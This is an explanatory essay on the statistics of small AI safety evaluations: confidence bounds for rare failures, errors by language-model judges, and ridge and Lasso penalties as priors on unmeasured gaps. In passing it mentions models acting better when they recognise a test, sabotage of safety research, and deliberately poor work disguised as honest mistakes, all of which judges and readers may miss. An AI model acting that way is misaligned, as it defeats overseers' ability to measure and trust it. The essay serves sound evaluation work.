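# Ridge and Lasso penalties as priors on what a small safety evaluation cannot measure

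## What a few hundred red-team trials can and cannot show

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model to find out how often the model does things it should not. In red-teaming, the testers try to provoke failures. Each attempt is one red-team trial, and a judge, often a second language model, reads the result and either flags it as a failure or lets it pass. The evaluation produces a count of flags, but the developer or regulator who wanted it needs to know the deployment failure rate (τ), which is the probability of a real failure each time somebody uses the model outside testing.

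The count of failures can differ from the true failure rate by chance, because another batch of trials would have given a different count. It can also differ because of facts the count doesn't reflect, such as how many failures the judge overlooks. Evaluators usually assume convenient values for these unmeasured facts. Sander Greenland (2009), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, addressed the same problem in epidemiology and proposed replacing the assumed value with a penalty, a term that discourages implausible values without ruling them out. How much such a penalty can add depends on how much the count shows by itself.

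Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials on an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. Each trial produces a long transcript, and an automated judge reads all 300 and flags 2. In a second case, with a different agent, the judge flags none. These numbers are invented, but they are close to real practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a suite of 297 scenarios in which models work as research agents inside an AI company, and it uses language-model graders and human reviewers to look for sabotage in the transcripts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed instance.

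### From a count to a range of rates

Let q be the flagged rate, the probability that the judge flags any one trial. If q is the same for every trial and no trial affects another, the number of flags k in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(k flags) = C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k trials get the flags. Before the test, q is a supposition and k is what varies. Afterwards k is known, and the evaluator reads the same expression as a function of q. Statisticians then call it the likelihood: the probability that each candidate rate would have given to the count that actually came up. For 2 flags in 300 it is proportional to q² × (1 − q)^298, which peaks at 2/300, or 0.67%. The peak is not sharp. A rate of 1% has a likelihood 83% as high as the peak, so the data hardly distinguish the two, whereas a rate of 3% manages less than 2%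 of the peak.

With no flags, the likelihood is (1 − q)^300 and the best-fitting rate is zero, but nobody should report zero as the answer. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026) records a case where the exact probability of success was known to be 1 in 70, yet 256 independent runs produced no successes, an outcome with a probability of about 2.5%. Resampling the data to get an error bar gave a band of zero width.

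The textbook error bar, which is the estimated rate q plus or minus 1.96 standard errors of √(q(1 − q)/n), fails in the same way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width when the estimate is 0. For 2 of 300 it runs from −0.25% to 1.6%, although a rate cannot be negative. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

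An exact bound for the clean sheet is easy to get. Look for the rate at which a clean sheet would be just 5% probable:

(1 − q)^300 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If the true flagged rate were above about 1%, 300 trials would produce no flags less than 5% of the time. This 1% limit is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound. With 2 flags in 300 trials, the bound is about 2.1%, the rate at which two or fewer flags would have a 5% probability. Conventions differ, so it helps to state which one is in use. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) splits the 5% between an upper and a lower tail, and its formula gives a bound of 1.2% for 300 trials with no flags.

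The rule of three approximates the one-sided bound as 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q. Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples above 30. Drug-safety staff use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

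The 95% means that, over many repeated evaluations, bounds computed this way would lie above the true flagged rate at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.99%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same formula for false alarms in a text detector, makes this point and adds that the evaluator must fix the number of trials in advance. Stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation. The paper also calculates that an evaluator needs 2,995 clean trials to get the bound below 0.1%.

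For the case with 2 flags, an interval on the logarithmic scale is more useful than a single bound. Errors in small rates matter in proportion. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give the example of a margin of 0.05, which is tolerable around a rate of 10% and far too wide around a rate of 0.1%. So write η = ln q. When q is small, (1 − q)^298 is close to e^(−300q), and the log of the likelihood is approximately

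2η − 300e^η

The slope of this curve is 2 − 300e^η, which is zero at q = 2/300. The second derivative is −300e^η, which equals −2 at the peak. A more sharply curved peak means a more precise estimate, and the standard error is one over the square root of the curvature, which here is 1/√2, or 0.71. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.39, and e^1.39 is almost exactly 4. The 95% interval therefore runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, or about 0.17% to 2.7%.

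This approximation is rough with only two events (the exact two-sided interval is about 0.08% to 2.4%), but it shows that relative precision depends on the number of flags, k, because the standard error of the log rate is 1/√k. The 298 clean transcripts help to locate the rate but don't narrow the interval in relative terms. A run with no flags needs separate treatment because the formula divides by zero when k is zero.

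Rare failures therefore take many trials to measure. McGrath and Burke calculate that estimating a failure rate to within plus or minus 40% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 trials when the rate is 1% and about 24,000 when it is 0.1%. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that directly measuring a rate near 1 in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Their method artificially raises the failure rate and extrapolates back down.

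### How far a clean sheet should move anyone's mind

A bound shows which rates the data make untenable. A regulator may care more about how much a clean result should change an opinion, and calculating that requires expressing the opinion as a prior. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible rates that represents what someone believed before the trials. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution of belief after the trials. With just two candidate rates, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other.

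Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to test runs with no harmful output. If the worrying harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 prompts with no harmful output give a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Someone who started with a 50% belief in the worse rate would lower it to about 44%. For the 300 clean trials of the companion case, the ratio is 0.86 and the belief drops only to 46%.

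Kaur calls the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling of an evaluation. In the direction of safety a simple benchmark reaches its ceiling with a clean sheet, as no result could be more reassuring. Relabelling or re-aggregating the same outputs afterwards cannot raise it. Turning the likelihood ratio around gives the number of clean trials an evaluator needs in order to cut the odds on the worse rate by a factor F:

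n ≥ ln F / ln[(1 − q_low)/(1 − q_high)] ≈ ln F / (q_high − q_low)

The number of trials required is inversely proportional to the difference between the two rates. Kaur calculated the sample sizes below, and the last column gives the same formula's result for 300 trials.

| Rates compared | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold | Cut in the odds from 300 clean trials |
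|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 4.5 times |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 1.16 times |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 1.015 times |

Kaur does not conclude from this that benchmarks are worthless. The top row shows that the absence of a harm is informative when the harm is common enough that one would expect to see it. Above a certain rate, seeing no failures even provides more evidence than seeing one would. For 300 trials and a halving of the rate, that threshold is roughly 0.23%. The ceiling also depends on the procedure. If a skilled red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But the campaign then counts as a single trial, however many prompts the red-teamer tried, and somebody has to establish those two percentages.

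All of these formulas assume independent trials, but the trials in real test sets are seldom independent. Testers write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that resists one prompt tends to resist others from the same template. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey sampling, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation among them. With thirty templates, ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rule of thumb and prefers to model the dependence directly. The 300 trials in the running example are assumed to be independent, so any later problem with them must have another cause.

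Most analysts who use priors put them on the whole range of rates rather than on two. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Updating it only requires adding the counts, so a Beta(a, b) prior with k flags in n trials becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. With the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the 300 clean trials give a 95% posterior limit of 0.99%, which matches the exact bound.

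The agreement depends partly on the choice of prior. Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is also commonly used as a neutral prior, gives 0.64% from the same data. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show how much the prior can change the limit. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old agent was known to cause reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%, sixteen times lower. They also note that neutral priors put half their probability on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. When the data contain no events, the limit depends heavily on the prior, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

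### More trials, and what they leave open

Here are two worlds in which the evaluator would see the same thing:

- World A: 0.67% of the trials contain a real failure, and the judge catches all of them.
- World B: 1.33% of the trials contain a real failure, and the judge catches half of them.

In both worlds the flagged rate is 0.67%. Every possible count, from 0 to 300, has the same probability in both, so the likelihood cannot distinguish them. The share of failures that the judge catches is a nuisance parameter, a quantity that is of no interest in itself but must be known or assumed to get from the data to the target. It is also unidentified, meaning that different values can give the data the same probabilities, in this case when the real failure rate shifts to compensate. Even unlimited data of this kind would not reveal its true value.

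Greenland expresses the same idea through the profile likelihood. For each value of the nuisance parameter, it gives the highest likelihood attainable by adjusting everything else. Plotted against those values, the profile likelihood forms a hill if the parameter is identified and a flat line if it is not, so a statistical test can't distinguish between values of an unidentified parameter. Greenland's example is a survey of how many people had a certain exposure, based on imperfect reports of it. The count of reports determines the proportion who report the exposure but doesn't constrain the difference between that proportion and the true one.

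Kher and colleagues note in a footnote that when the judge is itself random, the estimated rate describes the entire evaluation pipeline, not the model alone. Test results also may not carry over to deployment, as Kaur shows with an extreme example. Suppose a model fails only on a kind of request that testers almost never try but users make almost all the time. The tests will quite likely find no failures, even though the failure rate in deployment is close to 100%. Without some assumption that links the two settings, finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on failures in deployment. Nobody thinks the example describes a typical product, but ruling it out takes knowledge from outside the trials.

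The evaluator thus has two problems, and running more trials reduces only one of them, sampling error. If the budget grows a hundredfold, to 30,000 trials, and the judge flags 200, the standard error of the log rate falls from 1/√2 to 1/√200. The interval for the flagged rate tightens from a factor of 4 either way to a factor of 1.15, or about 0.58% to 0.77%. But Worlds A and B still differ as much as they did before, and the data still fit both equally well.

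In one respect, the larger study leaves the evaluator worse off. Anyone who treats the flagged rate as the real failure rate has assumed World A. With 300 trials, the interval, 0.17% to 2.7%, was wide enough to include World B's true failure rate of 1.33% as well. With 30,000 trials, the interval excludes 1.33% with great confidence. The larger study measures only the flagged rate more precisely, so if World B is the real one, a reader who takes that rate for the failure rate will be more confident in a wrong number.

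Sometimes other data can help, for instance if people reread a sample of the transcripts, but such checks take time and bring uncertain assumptions of their own. The evaluator has to make an assumption about whatever they leave open, because τ cannot be calculated otherwise. Leaving the matter out of the report amounts to assuming a perfect judge and a deployment that matches the test. Greenland objects to the equivalent habit in epidemiology because no informed observer believes the assumption, and intuition stays anchored to it anyway. But an evaluator who allows every conceivable value for the missing information cannot conclude anything about τ. The evaluator can instead choose an exact value or use a graded preference that treats some values as more plausible than others.

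## Write down what the trials do not measure

An evaluator has to name an unmeasured quantity before fixing it at one value or setting a graded preference among its possible values. The evaluator does this with an observation model, an equation that describes how real failures become a count of flags and has a symbol for each thing that can go wrong along the way. For the 300 red-team trials, the model has two steps, one for the judge and one for deployment.

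### From real failures to flags

Let p be the true failure rate in the trials, the probability that a trial contains a real failure whether or not anybody notices. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a trial that does contain one. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags a trial that does not. (Medical writers usually quote the specificity, which is 1 − f.) A flag can come about in two ways: the model fails and the judge catches it, or the model behaves and the judge raises an alarm anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives the flagged rate:

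q = sp + f(1 − p)

Worlds A and B both had f = 0, with s = 1 in the first and s = 0.5 in the second.

The second step goes from the trials to deployment:

τ = p × e^δ

Here δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the deployment failure rate to the trial failure rate. If δ is 0, the two rates are equal. If it is 0.69, failures are twice as common in deployment, and if it is −2.3, they are a tenth as common. Red-teamers try to provoke failures and most users don't, which lowers δ. But users also bring situations that no tester thought of, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test, both of which raise δ. The 300 transcripts don't show how these effects balance out.

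An evaluator who reports 2 flags in 300 trials as a failure rate of 0.67% assumes an exact value for each of these quantities.

| Sharp assumption | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| s = 1 | The judge recognised every real failure in 300 long transcripts |
| f = 0 | The judge never mistook acceptable behaviour for a failure |
| δ = 0 | Ordinary use produces failures exactly as often as deliberate attempts to provoke them |
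| Independent trials | The result of one trial gives no hint about any other, even when two prompts share a template |

The first three assumptions change the estimate, while the fourth mostly affects the width of the error bar. Greenland remarks that analysts borrow the binomial model uncritically from simple random surveys, and that no one could detect a failure of the model from the count and the total alone. An evaluator with trial-by-trial records can at least look for flags that cluster by template, but those records don't help with s, f or δ.

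### One number for the whole gap

For the final answer only the combined effect of the judge and the deployment matters. So define the gap parameter θ as the natural logarithm of the deployment failure rate divided by the flagged rate. Then

ln τ = ln q + θ

The trials estimate the first term, and everything they don't measure sits in the second. If there are no false alarms, q = sp, so p = q/s and τ = (q/s)e^δ. Taking logarithms gives

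θ = δ − ln s

Because s is at most 1, −ln s is never negative, so missed failures can only raise the gap. World A has θ = 0 and World B has θ = 0.69. If the judge catches half the failures and deployment produces them at a tenth of the test rate, θ is −2.30 + 0.69 = −1.61, and a flagged rate of 0.67% corresponds to a deployment failure rate of 0.13%. The two errors cancel if the judge catches half the failures and deployment produces them at half the test rate. θ is then 0, and the naive figure is correct only by coincidence.

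With false alarms the expression is longer:

θ = δ − ln(s − f) + ln(1 − f/q)

The last term is negative and decreases without bound as f approaches q, because nearly all the flags are then false and the real failure rate approaches zero.

The binomial likelihood for two flags does not depend on θ, so the profile likelihood of θ is flat until θ nears 5, where the gap would push τ above 1. The best-fitting q is 2/300 whether θ is 0, 1 or −3, and the probability of exactly two flags at that rate is 27%. A likelihood-ratio test of θ = 0 compares the best fit when θ is free with the best fit when θ is zero. Here the two fits are identical, so the test statistic is zero, as it would be for any other small count. An evaluator can correctly write that the trials gave no evidence against θ = 0, but should add that they could not have given any.

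The general form of this arrangement comes from Gustafson's *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (2005). Gustafson calls a set of parameters transparent when it separates the parameters that determine the distribution of the data from those that have no influence on it. Here q is in the first group and θ in the second. Greenland uses the same arrangement for errors in epidemiological data, defining the gap first as a difference between two proportions and then as a difference between log odds. When rates are no more than a few per cent, log odds and log rates are nearly equal, so θ is close to Greenland's second version.

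Gustafson also shows that once q is known, the posterior for θ, the unidentified part, is the same as the prior for θ given that q. Indirect learning about θ is still possible if the prior links θ to q. An evaluator might believe that models which fail rarely also fail subtly, so that judges miss more of their failures. A low count would then raise that evaluator's expectation of θ. The link would come entirely from the prior, though, and an evaluator who doesn't share the belief would learn nothing about θ from the same count.

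### Would a second judge help?

Running a second judge over the same transcripts still leaves more unknowns than measurements. Each transcript lands in one of four cells (both judges flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does), and the four shares give three independent numbers. The five unknowns are p and two error rates for each judge. Splitting the trials into two groups with different failure rates gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that the judges err independently of each other.

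Gustafson simulated this design for medical tests with 2,000 subjects. About 30% had the condition, and prevalence differed by seven percentage points between the two groups. With flat priors, the split model, which is identified, had a typical error of 6.4 percentage points. The unsplit model is not identified, but with rough priors on the tests' error rates, its typical error was only 1.9 or 3.7 points, depending on the prior. The split model does better when the groups differ a lot. For agents that fail once in a hundred trials, most cells would be nearly empty.

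Independence of errors is also a sharp assumption, and a doubtful one for language models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of several safety judges with human labels on responses from models under attack. On some kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### What the count does constrain

The flagged rate is a weighted average of s and f, so it has to lie between them. For any judge that does better than chance, s is larger than f, and therefore

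f ≤ q ≤ s

If 300 trials produce no flags, q is below 1% with 95% confidence, so f is below 1% as well. The other half of the inequality requires only that s be at least q, which can be true of a judge that misses 98 of 100 failures. Zero flags are therefore decent evidence that the judge rarely raises false alarms, but almost no evidence that it catches failures. Gustafson mentions the same asymmetry in studies of screening tests, where the data carry much more information about specificity than about sensitivity when a condition is rare.

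If we state priors for s and f instead of θ, the model is no longer transparent, because the data place limits on s and f. Greenland makes this point about the corresponding error rates in epidemiology. A shortcut that draws s and f from the prior and never updates them will then give wrong answers.

False alarms can still matter when f has an upper limit. With 2 flags in 300 trials, f = 0.67% and p = 0 fit the count perfectly, in which case both flags are false.

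### When false alarms swamp a rare failure

If a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a model fails in 0.1% of trials, then in 100,000 trials the judge would be expected to flag 85 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 other trials. About 8% of those 1,084 flags are real failures, and the flagged rate is almost eleven times the true failure rate. In 300 trials, an evaluator would expect about three flags, with a 77% chance that none of them is a real failure.

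False alarms distort the measured rate more than misses do here because their effect grows as failures become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that misses shrink a measured rate by a fixed proportion, whereas false alarms inflate it by a proportion roughly equal to the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate, which has no upper limit. If 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

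If s and f are known, solving the observation model for p removes both errors:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. In the example, it gives (1.084% − 1%)/(85% − 1%), which equals the correct 0.1%. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the evaluator took f to be 0.9%, the answer would more than double, to 0.22%, and if they took it to be 1.1%, the answer would be negative.

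The formula also requires s to exceed f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when s is only slightly larger, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate swings widely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the judge's measured false-alarm rate was 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the apparent rate fell below that. For a safety evaluation with 2 flags in 300 (0.7%), the same rule would give a failure rate of zero even if both flags were real.

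When an evaluation produces no flags, the numerator of the correction is −f, so the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. These were mostly faults of service, not harms, but the same arithmetic applies. A later set of 220 conversations showed the cause. The judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of them, but the gate ignored every note because its builders had connected it only to crashes and a few hard checks. Sensitivity therefore depends on every step from transcript to flag, and an evaluator who measures it on the judge model alone can get it badly wrong.

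### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

In practice s and f have to come from a calibration set, a collection of transcripts that have both a trusted human label and a verdict from the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty of the calibration. Let m₁ be the number of calibration transcripts with a real failure and m₀ the number without. In the notation used here (their positive cases are correct answers, not failures), the variance of the estimate of p is approximately

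[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The first term is the sampling error of the trials, the second is the uncertainty about false alarms, and the third is the uncertainty about misses. A judge that discriminates poorly makes all three terms larger by shrinking the denominator.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. To stop the interval collapsing when a count is zero, the method first adds one correct verdict and one error to each half of the calibration set, and about two flags and two passes to the trials. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals without the correction almost always missed it. But the simulated rates rose in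 steps of five percentage points, so none lay in the range that matters for rare failures.

Suppose the evaluator with 2 flags in 300 calibrates the judge on 200 transcripts without failures and 20 with real failures. The judge raises no false alarms on the 200 and catches 17 of the 20. The interval for the failure rate p then runs from 0 to 3.0%. More than a third of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate f, even though no false alarms were observed.

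Finding the 20 real failures is the hard part. If 1 trial in 150 contains a failure, people would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 20, or 20,000 at a rate of 0.1%. The two flagged transcripts can't substitute for these 20, because the judge selected them and its sensitivity depends on how many failures are among the 298 it passed. Even if somebody had found two failures independently and the judge flagged both, its sensitivity could still be as low as 22% (the exact one-sided 95% bound).

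Evaluators can get around the shortage by creating failures on purpose. Lee and colleagues show that their estimator still works when the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the trials, as long as the judge has the same error rates in both, for failures and for clean transcripts. For the example with p = 0.1%, their rule for the shortest interval gives about 24 clean transcripts per failure. The evaluator then no longer has to assume that s equals 1, but does have to assume that s is the same for planted and natural failures, and planted ones may be easier or harder to spot.

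### How often judges err

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) gives the most direct figures for agents. It tested five judges on 5,219 labelled records of agents at work. One of them, the language model GLM-5.2, caught 88% of the unsafe records in one collection and 77%, 60% and 31% in the other three. The 31% was for a collection about data leaking between connected services, which also had the longest records. GLM-5.2's false-alarm rates, calculated from the published precision and accuracy, were between about 1% and 4%. JEV, a model that returns fixed-format decisions instead of explanations, caught 69% of the leaks but also flagged about 17% of the safe records. Another judge returned a usable verdict on only 59% of all records, and a count of flags would not show how many records had no verdict.

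What the judge reads matters as much as the model behind it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk, generated correct runs and planted a single fault in copies of them. Some faults, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs at the same rate, so it had detected nothing. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It still caught only 18% of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies.

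*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared one judge's verdicts with human labels on responses from agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Adding the memory roughly quadrupled the judge's false-alarm rate, so an error rate measured on one agent may not hold for another.

| Judge and material | Real failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Gao: GLM-5.2, four collections of agent records | 88%, 77%, 60%, 31% | about 1% to 4% |
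| Wang and Gao: JEV, data-leak collection | 69% | about 17% |
| Mohammadi: request and reply only | 61% | 33% |
| Mohammadi: every step checked | 86% | 0 of 100 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*: agents without memory | 79 of 83 | 35 of 772 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*: agents with memory | 175 of 177 | 112 of 678 |

Other studies point to the same weaknesses but don't report both rates. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on whether a coding agent had read forbidden files, but struggled when they had to follow an instruction through a long log. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did. Judges can also flag far too many responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people agreed that 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses a judge had flagged as harmful were harmful.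 The labellers saw only flagged responses, so the study measured false flags but not missed failures.

In the running example, a sensitivity s between 31% and 88% puts −ln s between 1.17 and 0.13. At those sensitivities, if the flags are genuine, the failure rate in the trials is between 1.1 and 3.2 times the flagged rate. A false-alarm rate f of 1% or more is a worse problem, because a judge with f = 1% would raise about three flags on 300 transcripts that contain no failures.

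Missed failures distort comparisons between models less than they distort the rates themselves. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used judges to label political framing, not harm, and found very few false alarms (3 and 1 in 200 for the two judges) but many misses. The paper therefore treats its rates as lower bounds. It also shows that when outcomes are rare, the judge's unknown sensitivity cancels from the ratio of two rates, as long as it is the same for both. An evaluator could therefore conclude that one agent fails twice as often as another in the trials without knowing how often either fails.

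### What rereading the transcripts settles

Reading the two flagged transcripts takes an afternoon at most and removes most of the problem with f. If a competent person confirms that both contain real failures, the relevant false-alarm rate for the count is that of the judge and the reader together, which should be close to zero.

Rereading can also resolve some of the uncertainty about s, but it takes more work. Suppose people read 100 of the 298 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find no failures. If the judge had missed seven failures, there would still be more than a 5% chance that none of them were in the sample, so the judge may have caught only two failures out of nine. Reading all 298 would remove the sampling error but not the readers' own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations for defects. One marked 15 and the other 9, with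 8 in common, and seven of the eight disagreements were genuine defects that one of them had overlooked.

Human checks can also measure the wrong thing precisely. Greenland works through a study of whether antibiotics in pregnancy are associated with sudden infant death. The study relied on mothers' recollections and found an odds ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.83). Researchers then checked the medical records of some of the women. Treating the records as the truth lowered the odds ratio to 1.21 and widened the interval to 0.79 to 1.87, which includes no association. The check was worth doing, but a record shows that a doctor prescribed an antibiotic, not that the woman took it, and records also contain mistakes, so trusting them completely is another sharp assumption.

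The equivalent for an AI agent is a failure that a reader can't see in the transcript, such as deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake, or an action that is harmful only because of something the transcript doesn't record. Rereading the transcripts can't correct for these failures. It also can't reveal anything about δ, because every transcript comes from the test.

From here on, we assume that a human reader confirmed both flags in the running example. This removes false alarms from the gap, leaving θ = δ − ln s, where s now includes failures that neither the judge nor a reader would recognise. The same formula applies in the companion case, which had no flags to confirm.

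## Turn a sharp assumption into a penalty

With both flags confirmed, the evaluator in the running example still has to decide how to treat the gap θ. A penalty is a compromise between fixing θ at zero and leaving it free. The evaluator picks the value of θ that seems most plausible, called the centre μ, and adds a term D(θ) to the model's misfit. This term grows as θ moves away from μ.

### Why a penalty implies a prior

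Statisticians usually measure misfit as −2 ln L, where L is the likelihood. The factor of 2 lets them compare differences in misfit directly with standard tables, in which 3.84 is the usual 5% cut-off. Suppose the evaluator also has a prior density H(θ) for the gap. The posterior is proportional to L × H, so taking logs and multiplying by −2 gives

−2 ln(posterior) = −2 ln L(q) − 2 ln H(θ) + constant

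The term in H depends only on θ and adds to the misfit, which is exactly what a penalty does. So

D(θ) = −2 ln H(θ)

up to a constant, and minimising misfit plus penalty is the same as finding the peak of the posterior. The conversion also runs the other way, since any penalty implies a prior proportional to e^(−D(θ)/2). Greenland uses it in this direction as a check on whether a penalty makes sense in its context.

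A normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a density proportional to e^(−(θ − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the formula turns it into the ridge penalty:

D(θ) = (θ − μ)²/σ²

A Laplace prior, which looks like two exponential curves placed back to back, has a density proportional to e^(−|θ − μ|/b). It gives the Lasso penalty:

D(θ) = 2|θ − μ|/b

Many texts leave out the factor of two. Breheny, in *Penalized likelihood*, minimises −ln L plus a penalty of −ln H. This halves both terms and doesn't change the estimate unless the two conventions are mixed, which is an easy mistake to make. Greenland defines the penalty as −2 ln H but prints the Lasso penalty as |θ − μ|/b, which under that definition would make the prior twice as wide as intended. From here on, every penalty includes the factor of two.

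Misfit and penalty are in the same units, so an evaluator can compare them. A flagged rate of 3% fits the 2 flags in 300 trials 8.1 units worse than the best-fitting rate does. Under the ridge penalty used below, a tenfold gap adds 7.9 units. An evaluator who adopts that penalty therefore finds a tenfold gap about as hard to believe as a flagged rate of 3%, although only the doubt about the 3% rate is based on the trials.

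### From no information to infinite information

In World B, the judge misses half the failures and θ is 0.69. Under a ridge penalty centred on zero, World B's penalty is 0.7 when σ = 0.82, 48 when σ = 0.1, and about 4,800 when σ = 0.01. The last is more than any realistic amount of contrary evidence could offset. As σ goes to zero, the penalty becomes infinite everywhere except at the centre, so it becomes the sharp assumption θ = 0. Statisticians measure the information in a normal prior by 1/σ², so the sharp assumption is a prior with infinite information. The Lasso penalty has the same limit as b goes to zero.

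In the opposite limit, the penalty is zero everywhere and θ is unconstrained. *Approximate Bayesian logistic regression via penalized likelihood estimation with data augmentation* (Discacciati and Orsini, 2014) describes zero variance and infinite variance as the two extreme priors. Conventional analysis uses only these. George Box complained in 1980 that it was as if analysts could be in just two states of mind, "complete certainty or complete uncertainty".

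Another way to relax the assumption is to give a range for the gap, such as at most fivefold in either direction, and report every value of τ that the range allows. This amounts to a penalty of zero inside the range and infinity outside. Greenland objects that a narrow range may exclude the truth, while a range wide enough to be safe may leave a conclusion too vague to use. The penalty also treats a 4.9-fold gap as just as plausible as no gap, and a 5.1-fold gap as impossible.

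### What a scale claims

A scale of 0.82 means little to most readers, but an evaluator can start from a plain claim and work out the scale. Suppose the claim is "95% sure that the gap is within fivefold either way", so that the deployment failure rate is between a fifth of the flagged rate and five times the flagged rate. On the log scale the limits are ±ln 5, or ±1.61. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, and a Laplace distribution has a probability of e^(−t/b) of falling further than t from its centre. Therefore

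σ = ln 5 / 1.96 = 0.82

b = ln 5 / ln 20 = 0.54

The two priors agree about the fivefold limits but not about much else:

| Size of gap, in either direction | Ridge penalty | Probability of a gap at least this large | Lasso penalty | Probability of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.7 | 40% | 2.6 | 28% |
| Fivefold | 3.8 | 5% | 6.0 | 5% |
| Tenfold | 7.9 | 0.5% | 8.6 | 1.4% |
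| Twentyfold | 13.3 | 0.03% | 11.2 | 0.4% |

The Lasso prior puts more probability than the ridge prior both close to the centre and on very large gaps. It suits an evaluator who thinks the test is probably about right but could be badly wrong if it is wrong at all. The ridge prior suits someone who expects a moderate gap and finds a twentyfold one hard to imagine. The Lasso penalty also has a sharp corner at its centre, so a penalised estimate can equal the centre exactly.

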